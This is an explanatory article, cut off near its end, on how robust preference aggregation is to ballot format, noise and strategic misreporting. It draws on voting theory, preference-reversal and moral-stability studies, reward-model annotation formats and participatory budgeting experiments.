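# How robust is preference aggregation to the way people are asked, to noise and to misreporting?

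## What does it mean for a collective result to be robust?

Preference aggregation combines many people's preferences into one collective result, as an election does. Cities also do it when residents vote on which projects a public budget should pay for (participatory budgeting), and AI developers do it when they pay people to compare a model's responses and then train the model on those comparisons. The mathematical study of such procedures is called social choice theory. Roughly speaking, a result is robust if it survives changes in the input that shouldn't matter much, such as a different ballot design, a few mismarked ballots, or some people voting strategically or casting fake votes. The common ways of measuring how well a result survives these changes give different answers.

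### From preference to result

Each participant, such as a voter in an election or an annotator labelling data for an AI system, starts with a true preference over the alternatives the group can choose from. The organiser then asks for that preference in some elicitation format, such as naming a favourite, ranking all the alternatives, or rating each from 0 to 10. The participants' answers together form a profile, which an aggregation rule turns into a result.

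The organiser sees only people's answers, which may not match their preferences. Rey and Maly (2023), in *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*, give two reasons for this. Almost none of the rules they survey prevent strategic voting, and people with limited time and attention may fail to produce a faithful ballot even when they try. Theorists also often assume that a preference has a numerical strength, called its utility, but Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, allow that participants may not know these numbers themselves.

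Disturbances enter this chain at different points. Changing the question affects the chain before anyone answers, so the rule can receive different information even when people's preferences are fixed and they answer both questions honestly and correctly.

Honest errors can make a recorded answer differ from the true preference. In *On the Robustness of Preference Aggregation in Noisy Environments*, Procaccia, Rosenschein and Kaminka consider people who misunderstand their choices and robots whose messages arrive garbled. They say such faults are arguably more common than manipulation, which theorists have studied far more. Such errors are easy to make in participatory budgeting. Over 30% of the votes in Pabulib, a collection of real budgeting votes, involve at least 25 projects, and in *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023) suspect that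 some residents never informed themselves about the full list.

Strategic misreporting enters at the same point as honest error, but it is meant to change the result. The participant understands the question and knows the sincere answer, but gives a different one because they expect it to lead to a result they prefer. Fake or corrupted input involves no choice by a participant. An invented voter has no preference to misreport, and an intruder who alters stored answers can ignore what the people who gave them wanted.

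An organiser may be unable to tell mistakes, tactical votes and forgeries apart, because each can produce the same ballot. For example, a ballot for C from someone who likes B best could be any of the three.

### Nine participants, three winners

The example uses four voting rules and the concept of a Condorcet winner, all covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*. Under plurality, each participant names one alternative, and the one named most often wins. Under the Borda rule, participants rank the alternatives, each alternative earns one point for every alternative ranked below it on each ballot, and the highest total wins. Under approval voting, participants tick as many alternatives as they like, and the one with the most ticks wins. Under rating sums, also called score voting or range voting, participants grade every alternative on a fixed scale, and the highest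 total wins. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, and some sets of rankings have none.

Now suppose nine participants rate three alternatives from 0 to 10.

| Participants | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

The winner depends on what the organiser asks and how the answers are added up.

| Question and rule | A | B | C | Winner |
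|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a favourite (plurality) | 4 | 2 | 3 | A |
| Rank all three (Borda) | 8 | 11 | 8 | B |
| Rate from 0 to 10 (rating sums) | 40 | 27 | 48 | C |
| Approve everything above 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | C |
| Approve the top two | 4 | 9 | 5 | B |

B is also the Condorcet winner, beating A by 5 votes to 4 and C by 6 to 3. The voters have the same preferences in every row and report them truthfully.

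Part of the variation comes from the rule, not the question. A ranking contains each person's favourite, so an organiser could apply plurality to the ranking ballots and elect A, whereas Borda elects B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which one set of rankings produces three different winners under plurality, Borda and Condorcet. In the two approval rows, only the instruction about where to stop ticking differs. The rule, the ballot paper and the people are the same, so any difference in the result comes from the question.

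Pierczyński and Skowron (2019), in *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules*, show that approval voting can elect the best or the worst candidate for the same preferences, depending on how many candidates each voter approves. They place voters and candidates as points in a space and let each voter approve every candidate within some radius. The optimal candidate is the one with the smallest total distance to all voters. For any arrangement of points, some choice of radii makes approval voting elect the optimal candidate. If every voter approves everyone, all candidates tie and the rule may pick the worst.

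Each of the three has a case for being the real winner. A has the most first places, but five of the nine people rate it 0. B wins every head-to-head vote, but seven of the nine give it a 1. C has the highest total, but that makes it the winner only if one person's 10 is worth the same as another's. Six of the nine prefer B to C, each by only a single point.

In the same group, the two B supporters can misreport under plurality by naming C instead, which makes C win by 5 to 4 and gives them a result they rate 9 rather than one they rate 0. A rule is strategyproof if no participant can ever gain by misreporting, so plurality is not strategyproof. A misreport can also backfire. Under rating sums, if one B supporter tries to help B by lowering C from 9 to 0, C's total falls to 39 and A wins with 40. A also wins if a C supporter reads the scale upside down by mistake, or if a single fake participant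 gives A a 10 and the others 0.

### Four measures of robustness

The simplest test of robustness is whether the winner stays the same when ballots change slightly, but no useful rule passes it in every case. Procaccia and colleagues prove that any rule capable of electing more than one alternative has some profile at which swapping two adjacent alternatives on one ballot changes the winner. A series of such swaps can turn any profile into any other, so if no swap ever changed the winner, every profile would have the same one.

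Researchers therefore work with probabilities. Procaccia and colleagues take the worst profile for each rule and compute the chance that the winner survives random swaps. In *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022), Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues start from a given election instead. They replace every ballot with a noisy copy, where small changes are more likely than large ones, and look for the noise level at which the original winner's chance of winning drops below 50%.

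These two versions can rank the same rules in opposite orders. With ten alternatives and one random swap, plurality keeps its winner with probability at least 8/9 on any profile, while Borda's worst-case probability is 1/10 or lower. But Boehmer and colleagues found that on synthetic elections, plurality tended to produce the least robust winners of five rules, and Borda came second only to Copeland's rule, which scores alternatives by their head-to-head victories and defeats. Borda's worst case is a perfect tie among all ten alternatives, where nearly any swap changes the result. Calling one rule more robust than another therefore means little without specifying the profiles and the noise. Both versions also measure only whether the winner changes, so a switch between two alternatives that everyone likes equally counts as much as a switch from the best to the worst.

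Another approach is to count how many inputs must change to alter the result. In elections, this is usually the margin of victory, the smallest number of voters who would have to change their ballots. *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek, 2026) explains that if this number is small, tampering could have decided the election and a detailed audit may be in order.

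The count does not measure how large each change is. Boehmer and colleagues compare two elections in which *a* leads *b* by 50 first places to 49. *a*'s supporters all rank *b* second in one election and last in the other. The margin of victory under plurality is one in both, although an *a* supporter who switches to *b* only has to move it up from second place in the first election and has to move it up from last place in the second. Something similar holds for the nine participants. Under plurality, a single changed ballot unseats A outright only if an A supporter switches to C, which that supporter rates 0. Two changed ballots are much easier to imagine, because the B supporters rate C just one point below B.

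A margin of victory also describes only the worst case. It is the same whether only one particular voter could change the result or any one of fifty could. This is a defect when the concern is accidental errors, but it seems about right for deliberate attacks, since an attacker will look for the ballots that can change the result.

Social welfare, the sum or average of all participants' utilities from a result, can be used to measure how much is lost when the result is wrong, which neither approach captures. If the ratings in the example are true utilities, C provides 48, A provides 40 and B provides 27. Electing A therefore loses a sixth of the achievable welfare, and electing B, the Condorcet winner, loses almost half. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable welfare and the welfare of the result the rule picks from limited answers.

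Anshelevich and colleagues use an example with two alternatives to show that some loss is unavoidable. Suppose half the participants prefer *a* and half prefer *b*. The rankings give no reason to choose one over the other, so suppose the rule picks *a*. But *a*'s supporters may value both alternatives at about 1/2, while *b*'s supporters value *b* at 1 and *a* at 0. With *n* participants, the total value of *a* is then about *n*/4, and that of *b* is about 3*n*/4, three times as much.

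The welfare measure is weak because it depends on individual utilities that nobody observes and assumes that they can be compared between people. Because it adds these utilities together, it also doesn't account for who bears a loss. And when two alternatives offer equal welfare, small mistakes on ballots can repeatedly switch the winner without any loss in welfare, even though each switch matters to the candidate who loses.

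Many procedures produce a ranking, a committee or a budget, and the natural measure of their robustness is how much the result changes. For rankings, one can count the pairs of alternatives whose order changes. Plurality gives the three alternatives the order A, C, B, but the head-to-head votes give B, C, A, so every pair is reversed.

In *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules*, Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2017) count how many members of an elected committee can change after one swap on one ballot. In their example, experts rank project proposals for a funding agency, and one expert realises that two neighbouring proposals should be swapped. If the agency picks the proposals with the highest Borda scores, at most one funded project changes. Under single transferable vote, which fills seats by eliminating weak candidates and transferring their support, the correction can replace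 every funded project. For each established rule they examined, a single swap could change either at most one member or the whole committee.

The effect of an error depends on its kind as well as its size. Faliszewski and colleagues study a rule that splits one point equally among the candidates a voter approves. Adding a single approval can change every member of the committee, because it shrinks the share of every other candidate that voter approves. Moving an approval from one candidate to another doesn't change the size of the shares, and at most one seat changes.

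Distance counts a swap at the bottom of a ranking the same as one at the top, and a replaced committee member the same whether the newcomer is nearly as popular or widely disliked. It does, however, measure how much the outcome changed, while a yes-or-no test records only whether it changed. In a 2019 budgeting vote in Wrzeciono Młociny, Boehmer and colleagues found that randomly flipping 0.24% of the approvals changed the outcome more often than not. That figure alone does not show whether the change was one marginal project or a whole new budget, which is a reason to also track each project's chance of funding as noise increases, as they do.

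### Robustness against responsiveness

A rule that always elects A, whatever anyone answers, does perfectly on three of these measures, because its winner never changes, no number of altered ballots can unseat A, and its result never moves. Its flaw appears only on the welfare measure. The same problem arises in statistics when estimating an average from data that are partly bad. An estimator's breakdown point is the fraction of the data an adversary must corrupt to push the estimate arbitrarily far off. An estimator that always returns zero has a breakdown point of one, the highest possible, "but is completely useless" (*Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients*, 2020). Requiring the estimate to shift along with the data when all the data shift rules out such estimators. No estimator of the mean that meets this condition can have a breakdown point much above one half, so even this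 minimal responsiveness lowers the maximum nominal robustness by about half.

*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) considers a close parallel in voting theory, a vote between two alternatives in which machines record each vote wrongly with some small probability, say 1%, independently of one another. Requiring that each alternative win half the time when votes are random excludes constant rules, which always pick the same alternative. Of the remaining rules, dictatorship is the least likely to give the wrong result. It does so only if the machine misrecords the dictator's vote, a 1% risk, whereas in a large electorate voting at random, errors flip a simple majority about 6% of the time.

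*Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (2014) calls this "somewhat disappointing from the standpoint of election fairness" and adds a limit on each voter's influence, which is the probability that their vote decides the outcome. A dictator's influence is 1. Under majority rule with *n* voters, each voter's influence is about √(2/(π*n*)), or 0.8% for ten thousand voters. According to a theorem reviewed in *Designing Stable Elections* (2020), majority rule is the most stable among a reasonable class of methods when every voter's influence must be negligible.

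Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, define responsiveness directly, as the probability that the outcome agrees with a given individual's preference. They require at least one person's responsiveness to exceed one half. Otherwise the inverse rule, which always picks the opposite outcome, would serve every member at least as well. A constant rule, which always picks the same alternative, fails this requirement whenever everyone is likely to prefer the other one. The requirement is still weak, since a dictatorship meets it because the outcome always agrees with the dictator's preference.

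The same tension exists in the everyday rules. Plurality withstands a single random swap so well because it counts only first choices, and most swaps happen lower in the ranking. For the same reason, it elects A in the example even though a majority of the participants put A last.

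## Do people state the same preferences when the question changes?

The nine participants in the earlier example had fixed ratings in mind whichever ballot they filled in, but real people may not. Researchers can check this by asking the same person about the same alternatives in two different ways, or in the same way on different days, and seeing whether the answers are consistent.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

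The best-known mismatch is preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of gambles with roughly equal average winnings. One was a safe bet, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Someone with a settled preference should put the higher price on the bet they choose.

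In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Their answers on six pairs combined like this:

| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

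The students chose the safe bet about half the time but put the higher price on the long shot in 88% of cases. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Students rarely chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher, and 83% never did. If these students had voted on which gamble to play, the result would have been nearly tied if votes followed their choices, but the long shot would have won by a wide margin if votes followed their prices.

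Reversals were less frequent when Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for the highest price people would pay to play a bet. People then named lower prices, especially for long shots, but still priced the long shot higher in about half the cases where they had chosen the safe bet. In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel and heard their earlier answers before giving final ones. Six reversed every time they chose the safe bet, and five sometimes reversed. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas, even for bets that lose money on average. Grether and Plott brought the finding to economists' attention in 1979.

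### Carelessness, cycles and overpricing

Perhaps people just make mistakes. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this with a model in which each person has one true preference and accidentally reports the opposite at some fixed rate when choosing and at another fixed rate when pricing. Let *p* be the probability that a person truly prefers the safe bet, and let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the four shares in the table, read row by row. The model then implies

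*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)).

The left side can't exceed 0.25, but the three experiments gave values between about 0.27 and 0.32. Since these are not far above the limit, Lichtenstein and Slovic also tried the closest possible value, *p* = 1/2. In that case the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but their rates were 42.5% and 3.1%.

This rules out errors that are equally likely in both directions, but the pricing question could still push people towards the long shot, which is roughly what Lichtenstein and Slovic think happens. On their account, people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but not far enough. People who choose between two bets don't have this starting point.

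Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The more the long shot could lose compared with the safe bet, the more people chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82), but the difference in losses had no such effect on prices. The ratio between the two prizes correlated with how many people priced the long shot higher (0.55) but not with how many chose the safe bet (−0.03).

Another explanation is that people answer honestly and accurately, but their preferences violate transitivity, the assumption that someone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. A person could prefer the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safe bet. They would then choose the safe bet but truthfully price the long shot higher. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) concluded that neither such cycles nor violations of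 two other standard assumptions about choice under risk can adequately explain the reversals. They attributed the reversals mainly to people overpricing long shots, because people asked for a price in dollars give extra weight to the payoff, which is also in dollars.

Error may still play a part. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, timed people's choices and found that those involved in reversals took longer. They attribute their results to a combination of overpricing and imprecise preferences, meaning that people evaluate the same gamble slightly differently each time.

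### Constructed preferences or measurement error?

These results may mean that people often have no preference until someone asks, and then construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. Or people may have a stable preference that each question measures with some error. The experiments above don't show which explanation is right, because a pricing question could produce the same results whether it distorts a stable preference or helps to create a new one.

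Asking the same question repeatedly can help show why answers change. If a person has a stable preference but makes random errors, they should have one usual answer and depart from it mostly when the alternatives are close in value. Their answers should agree as well two weeks apart as two days apart. If the preference itself is drifting, agreement should fall as the gap grows. Asking repeatedly in several formats tests more directly whether people construct their preferences in response to the question, since random error should average out and leave the same usual answer in each format. A persistent difference between formats could still mean that one of them is biased.

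If reversals are mistakes, people should also want to correct them once they see them. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students from the real-money experiment who had reversed. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after the experimenter showed how he could exploit them. He could sell them the long shot at their own high price, swap it for the safe bet they said they preferred, buy that back at their lower price, and start again. Two refused to change anything. The interviewer pressed harder the longer a student held out, so agreement is weak evidence that the original answer was a mistake. The two refusals are stronger evidence that it was not, but they come from only two people.

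Aggregating many people's answers tends to cancel out random errors, but not a bias that the question introduces into everyone's answers. If people construct their preferences when they are asked, there may also be no earlier preference for the aggregation rule to recover.

### The same moral question on different days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 of these questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

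On the pairs where almost everyone agreed, people departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time. On the four pairs that divided the participants most, they did so 10% to 14% of the time. Nobody can depart from their usual answer more than half the time, so these rates are higher than they may look. If someone departs from theirs 14% of the time, independently on each occasion, two of their answers to the same question will differ about 24% of the time.

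Haste doesn't seem to be the cause. In the larger study, people took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one question. They also had to confirm each choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers. It gives every patient a score and makes the chance of choosing one patient over another a logistic function of the difference between their scores. People's answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer. Noise around a stable preference would produce this pattern, but so would thinking the case through afresh each time.

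In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with 404 people who gave valid answers in three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on questions that involved more trade-offs. They also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the models from two sessions picked the same patient. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, which random error alone wouldn't explain. But the correlation was only −0.12, so drift accounts for a small part of the variation over these two weeks.

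Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues say these participants may have been tired, or may have worked out what they cared about. An AI developer who wants to follow people's considered views would discard the later answers in the first case and prefer them in the second. Because the choices look the same either way, Keswani and colleagues want future studies to ask participants for their reasons as well.

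They also trained models to predict each person's choices. In one kind of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since no fixed prediction can match a person who gives both answers to the same question. But for three of the four sessions used for training, predictions for the least stable group also got worse as more time passed after training, so part of the difference may be due to the models going out of date.

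### Rating AI responses or comparing them

AI developers also have to choose how to ask. To train a reward model, which scores an AI system's responses, they can have annotators rate each response separately or say which of two is better. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared the two methods on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. One group of annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7, and another picked the better response in each pair or called the two equal. Bansal and colleagues pooled the answers of three annotators for each method and checked whether the ratings implied the same result as the comparison.

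People's ratings and comparisons didn't match for 59.4% of the pairs. When the language model GPT-3.5 did the annotating, the figure was 58%. Most of the human mismatches involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other, which happened in about 45% of pairs. The two formats favoured opposite responses in 14.2%. Agreement was still poor. The human ratings and comparisons matched 40.6% of the time, and they would have matched about 33% of the time if they had been unrelated but had produced ties and wins as often as they did.

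It is hard to say how much of this came from the format, because thirteen people gave the ratings and a different thirteen made the comparisons. Any effect of the format is therefore mixed with ordinary disagreement between people. That disagreement was large even within the comparison format, where a fourth annotator agreed with the combined verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, with a tie on just one side counted as half an agreement.

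Bansal and colleagues think annotators look for different qualities when rating responses than when comparing them, but their evidence is mixed. They report that people gave denser responses higher ratings and cared more about accuracy when comparing. In one of their examples, however, the people comparing preferred the denser response, and the people rating marked it down. Lichtenstein and Slovic, by contrast, could predict the direction of the reversals.

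Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings of two responses shown together, on the same 1-to-7 scale as the single ratings. The order implied by the paired ratings was inconsistent with the order from single ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons. Seeing a response next to another may change how people judge it. But a second round of single ratings might also have been inconsistent with the first quite often, and without one we can't tell how much of the 58% comes from showing the responses together.

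To test the effect on trained models, they trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions, and human annotators judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. When the annotators compared responses directly, ordinary Alpaca responses won 33.9% of the time, the ratings-trained model's picks 39.2%, and the comparison-trained model's picks 45.1%. When the annotators gave ratings instead, the ratings-trained model improved on ordinary Alpaca by 5 percentage points and the comparison-trained model by 4.3, a difference too small with 553 instructions to show that training on ratings was better. Training on comparisons had a clear advantage only when the evaluation also used comparisons.

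### Which budget is closest to the one a person wants?

Aggregation rules often require more information about preferences than people provide. In one form of participatory budgeting, each person states their ideal division of the money, and a rule combines these into one budget. Almost nobody gets exactly their ideal, so theorists have to make assumptions about how people feel about budgets that differ from it.

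Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, show that the budget a person is predicted to prefer can depend heavily on the assumed model of their preferences. Suppose someone's ideal split of 100 units is 50, 30 and 20. Three common models each predict a different favourite among the alternatives below. The first adds up the differences from the ideal, the second uses straight-line distance from it, and the third, Leontief utility, uses the smallest share of ideal funding that any item receives.

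| Budget | Total difference | Straight-line distance | Smallest share of ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41, 30, 29 | **18** | 12.7 | 0.82 |
| 43, 40, 17 | 20 | **12.6** | 0.85 |
| 43, 26, 31 | 22 | 13.6 | **0.86** |

If people have Leontief utilities, the rule that maximises the product of everyone's utilities is safe from manipulation, even by groups who coordinate their misreports. We can infer little from this about people who judge budgets in some other way.

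Amster and colleagues tested the models directly in 82 polls of Israeli voters. Participants gave their ideal budget and then chose between pairs of other budgets, which the researchers designed so that two models predicted different choices. None of the five models tested did well in every matchup. Each had at least one in which it correctly predicted at least 90% of the choices for fewer than a quarter of participants.

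One reason is that these distance measures treat a cut and an increase of the same size as equally bad, and treat every item alike. Fewer than 10% of participants came close to doing both. But almost 90% answered consistently with a weaker assumption, single-peaked preferences, which roughly means that a budget gets better as it moves towards the person's ideal.

The 90% threshold is demanding for one-off answers. If people waver on close budget choices as much as on close kidney choices, someone who follows a model could easily fail. Amster and colleagues allowed for errors of up to 20% in how people judge distances, which helped some models considerably, especially straight-line distance, but left most of the remaining inconsistencies unexplained. The weaker assumption may have succeeded partly because its questions were easier, since a budget that lies directly on the way to someone's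 ideal is easier to recognise as an improvement. Only 1,778 of the 3,408 sets of answers passed the attention checks, so the results describe the more careful half.

### What forced choices hide

Participants in the kidney studies had to pick one of two patients. Anyone who thought the two equally deserving had to pick arbitrarily, and that pick would count as a preference in the data. Some of the instability in close decisions may come from these arbitrary picks.

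An "equal" or "indifferent" button fixes this only if the rule uses it. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, human annotators called 31% of pairs equal and GPT-3.5 called 47% equal. The researchers dropped the ties before training on GPT-3.5's comparisons, because the standard training method for comparisons needs a winner. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare policies for allocating scarce critical care beds to Covid-19 patients, and let them answer "indifferent". They used this answer as evidence that the two policies' utilities for that person differ by no more than a margin of error, which narrows down what the person values. But their experiment compared ways of selecting the questions, so it doesn't show how much the "indifferent" option helped.

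Indecision differs from indifference in how people respond to a small change. Someone who considers two patients exactly equal should choose one if its prognosis becomes slightly better. Someone torn between a parent of young children and a patient who has waited much longer may remain torn after the same change. A survey with an "equal" button records indifference and indecision as the same answer, and a survey that forces a choice records neither.

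Some people object to the choice they are asked to make. The Moral Machine, a large online experiment that Johnston and colleagues discuss, asked people to choose between two outcomes of a dilemma facing a self-driving car. Participants who believed the car should ignore people's ages couldn't express this by choosing whom to save. If they picked at random, their answers would cancel out on age, and any preference for saving the young in the combined results would come from everyone else. We then couldn't tell from the results how many participants wanted age to be ignored.

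People who compare AI responses often can't answer "neither". Choosing the less harmful of two harmful responses is therefore recorded the same way as choosing the better of two excellent ones. A reward model trained only on comparisons learns from the difference between two scores, so raising both by the same amount fits the data equally well. Rating each response separately would distinguish the two cases, for example with 2 and 1 for the harmful pair and 7 and 6 for the excellent pair.

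## Does the winning outcome change with the ballot?

Individual answers can change with the ballot while the collective result stays the same, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Participatory budgeting is useful for checking whether they do, since cities use many different ballots for much the same decision. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023) lists some of these ballots. Residents could approve up to 3 projects in Rome and up to 15 in Warsaw, distribute 5 points in Strasbourg, and rank 3 projects in Kraków.

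### Greedy selection and equal shares

Most cities fund the project with the most votes, then the next, and so on until the money runs out, skipping any project that costs more than what is left. Researchers call this greedy selection. The main alternative is the method of equal shares, which Aarau in Switzerland and two Polish towns first used in 2023. It notionally gives each voter an equal share of the budget, and a project can win only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares.

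Suppose ten residents have €100,000 to spend. On one ballot, each resident ticks two projects, a large one and a small one. On another, each may tick up to three projects, but only three residents use the extra tick. All three want the sports hall, and they use the extra tick for the swimming pool.

| Project | Cost | Votes with two ticks | Votes with up to three ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports hall | €80,000 | 6 | 6 |
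| Swimming pool | €80,000 | 4 | 7 |
| Trees | €20,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Bike racks | €30,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Benches | €30,000 | 3 | 3 |

With two ticks, greedy selection funds the hall, skips the pool, and spends the last €20,000 on trees. With three ticks, the pool beats the hall by one vote and gets the €80,000 instead. Changing the ballot has moved 80% of the budget, although nobody has changed their mind about any project.

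Under equal shares, each resident starts with €10,000. At each step, the rule considers the projects that their supporters can still afford and funds the one with the lowest cost per vote. The hall's six supporters have €60,000 between them and the pool's seven have €70,000, so neither group can pay €80,000. The rule funds the trees first, at €5,000 per supporter, then the bike racks and the benches, at €10,000 per supporter. The remaining €20,000 is too little for the hall or the pool, so the trees, racks and benches win on both ballots.

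Greedy selection is sensitive here because a one-vote lead decides who gets most of the money. Under equal shares, extra votes for the pool matter only once its supporters can afford it. This makes the outcome more stable, but the hall loses on both ballots even though six of the ten residents want it. In practice, too, equal shares often replaces a large, popular project with several cheap ones, according to *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024). In Aarau, it selected 17 projects, ten more than greedy selection would have.

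Another version of equal shares assumes that a project's value to its supporters is proportional to its cost. It first funds the affordable project with the most votes, rather than the one with the lowest cost per vote. In the example, the result is the same.

### Six formats in a hypothetical city

Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, compared the two rules across six ballots. They recruited just over 1,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and set up four elections in an imaginary city. Two had 10 projects and two had 20, all with a budget of 500,000 and with descriptions and costs from real votes. Each person voted in one election, using one of these formats:

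- approve a limited number of projects
- approve every project worth at least a set number of points
- choose a set of projects that fits within the budget, known as knapsack voting
- rank all projects by value
- rank all projects by value for money
- divide 100 points among the projects

This made 24 combinations of election and format, with about 75 people in each. An average of 58 per combination passed a test of whether they remembered the task and their own vote. For each combination, Fairstein and colleagues drew 40 of these voters at random, applied both rules to their ballots, and repeated this 200 times.

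Under equal shares, most projects won funding either in every draw or in none, and the ballot format made almost no difference to which projects won. Under greedy selection, the winners usually varied both between formats and between draws from the same format.

To measure the variation between draws, Fairstein and colleagues used entropy. If a project wins in a fraction *f* of the draws and there are *m* projects, the entropy is

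−(1/*m*) Σ [*f* log₂ *f* + (1 − *f*) log₂(1 − *f*)],

where the sum runs over all projects. A project that always wins or always loses contributes nothing, and one that wins half the time contributes the most. If eight of ten projects have a certain fate and the other two win half the time, the entropy is 0.2. The highest possible value is 1.

Two random draws of 40 from the same 58 people have about 28 people in common, so some of the stability comes from this overlap. Fairstein and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with draws of 10, 20 and 30. Entropy rose as the draws got smaller, but it was almost always lower for equal shares than for greedy selection. The exception was knapsack voting, where greedy selection did about as well in two of the four elections. These draws imitate low turnout only if non-voters are a random selection, which Fairstein and colleagues say is unlikely.

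The comparison between formats is harder to interpret because a different group of people used each one. Greedy selection gave different winners for different draws from a single group, so it would probably have given different winners for the six groups even if they had all used the same ballot. Some of its apparent sensitivity to the format is therefore due to differences in who voted.

The stability of equal shares may also be due in large part to the projects' costs. Fairstein and colleagues had to infer how much each project was worth to each voter, and on the approval and knapsack ballots they counted every selected project as worth 1, regardless of its cost. In one election, costs ran from 24,000 for bus-arrival monitors to 320,000 for a public toilet. The toilet needed more than 13 times as many votes as the monitors to match their cost per vote, and changing the ballot is unlikely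 to shift votes that much. Expensive projects rarely won under equal shares, and Fairstein and colleagues suspect that counting every selected project as worth 1 is the reason. A rule that always funded the cheapest projects, regardless of the votes, would get a perfect score on both of their tests.

### The same people with six ballots

Yang and colleagues avoided the first of these problems by giving all six of their ballots to the same 180 students in Zurich. The students voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 projects, each costing either 5,000 or 10,000 francs. On the six ballots, they approved any number of projects, approved exactly five, distributed 5 points, distributed 10 points, ranked five projects, and distributed 10 points among the five they had ranked.

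Students were asked to pick five projects, and later to pick five and rank them. Only 41% chose the same five both times, although 77% changed at most one. These changes mostly cancelled out in the totals, and five of the six formats gave each project a similar share of the votes. The exception was the ballot with no limit, on which students approved 10.6 projects on average and votes were spread much more evenly.

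Yang and colleagues then applied greedy selection and equal shares to each set of ballots, at nine budgets from 10,000 to 50,000 francs. They counted the projects that won under one format but not the other, so replacing one winner with another counts as two differences. They also tried a version of each rule that ranks projects by votes per franc.

| Rule | Average difference between two formats |
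|---|---|
| Greedy, by votes | 1.69 |
| Greedy, by votes per franc | 1.79 |
| Equal shares, by votes | 1.13 |
| Equal shares, by votes per franc | 1.24 |

Even under greedy selection, changing the ballot format replaced less than one project on average. Yang and colleagues found no substantial difference in the winners between formats, excluding the ballot with no limit.

Equal shares was still the more stable rule, and here that doesn't seem to be because it favours cheap projects. The version of equal shares that goes by votes was at least as stable as the one that favours cheap projects, and taking cost into account didn't make greedy selection more stable. But the most expensive projects in Zurich cost only twice as much as the cheapest, so price may still explain much of the stability in the earlier experiment.

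The experiment may understate the effect of the format. The students all used the ballots in the same order and in quick succession, so they could remember and repeat their earlier answers. The last two ballots are also similar by design, because they cover the same five projects. The students earned more if their chosen projects won, which could have drawn them all towards likely winners, but they said that a project's chances mattered little to them (1.99 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5).

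### A second ballot for city voters

People spending imaginary money may vote differently from residents who will live with the result. Gelauff and Goel (2024), in *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, used votes from real budgeting processes, mostly in the United States, on an online platform run by Stanford University. In some of these processes, residents who had cast their official ballot could then fill in a second ballot of a different type, which listed the same projects and was used only for research.

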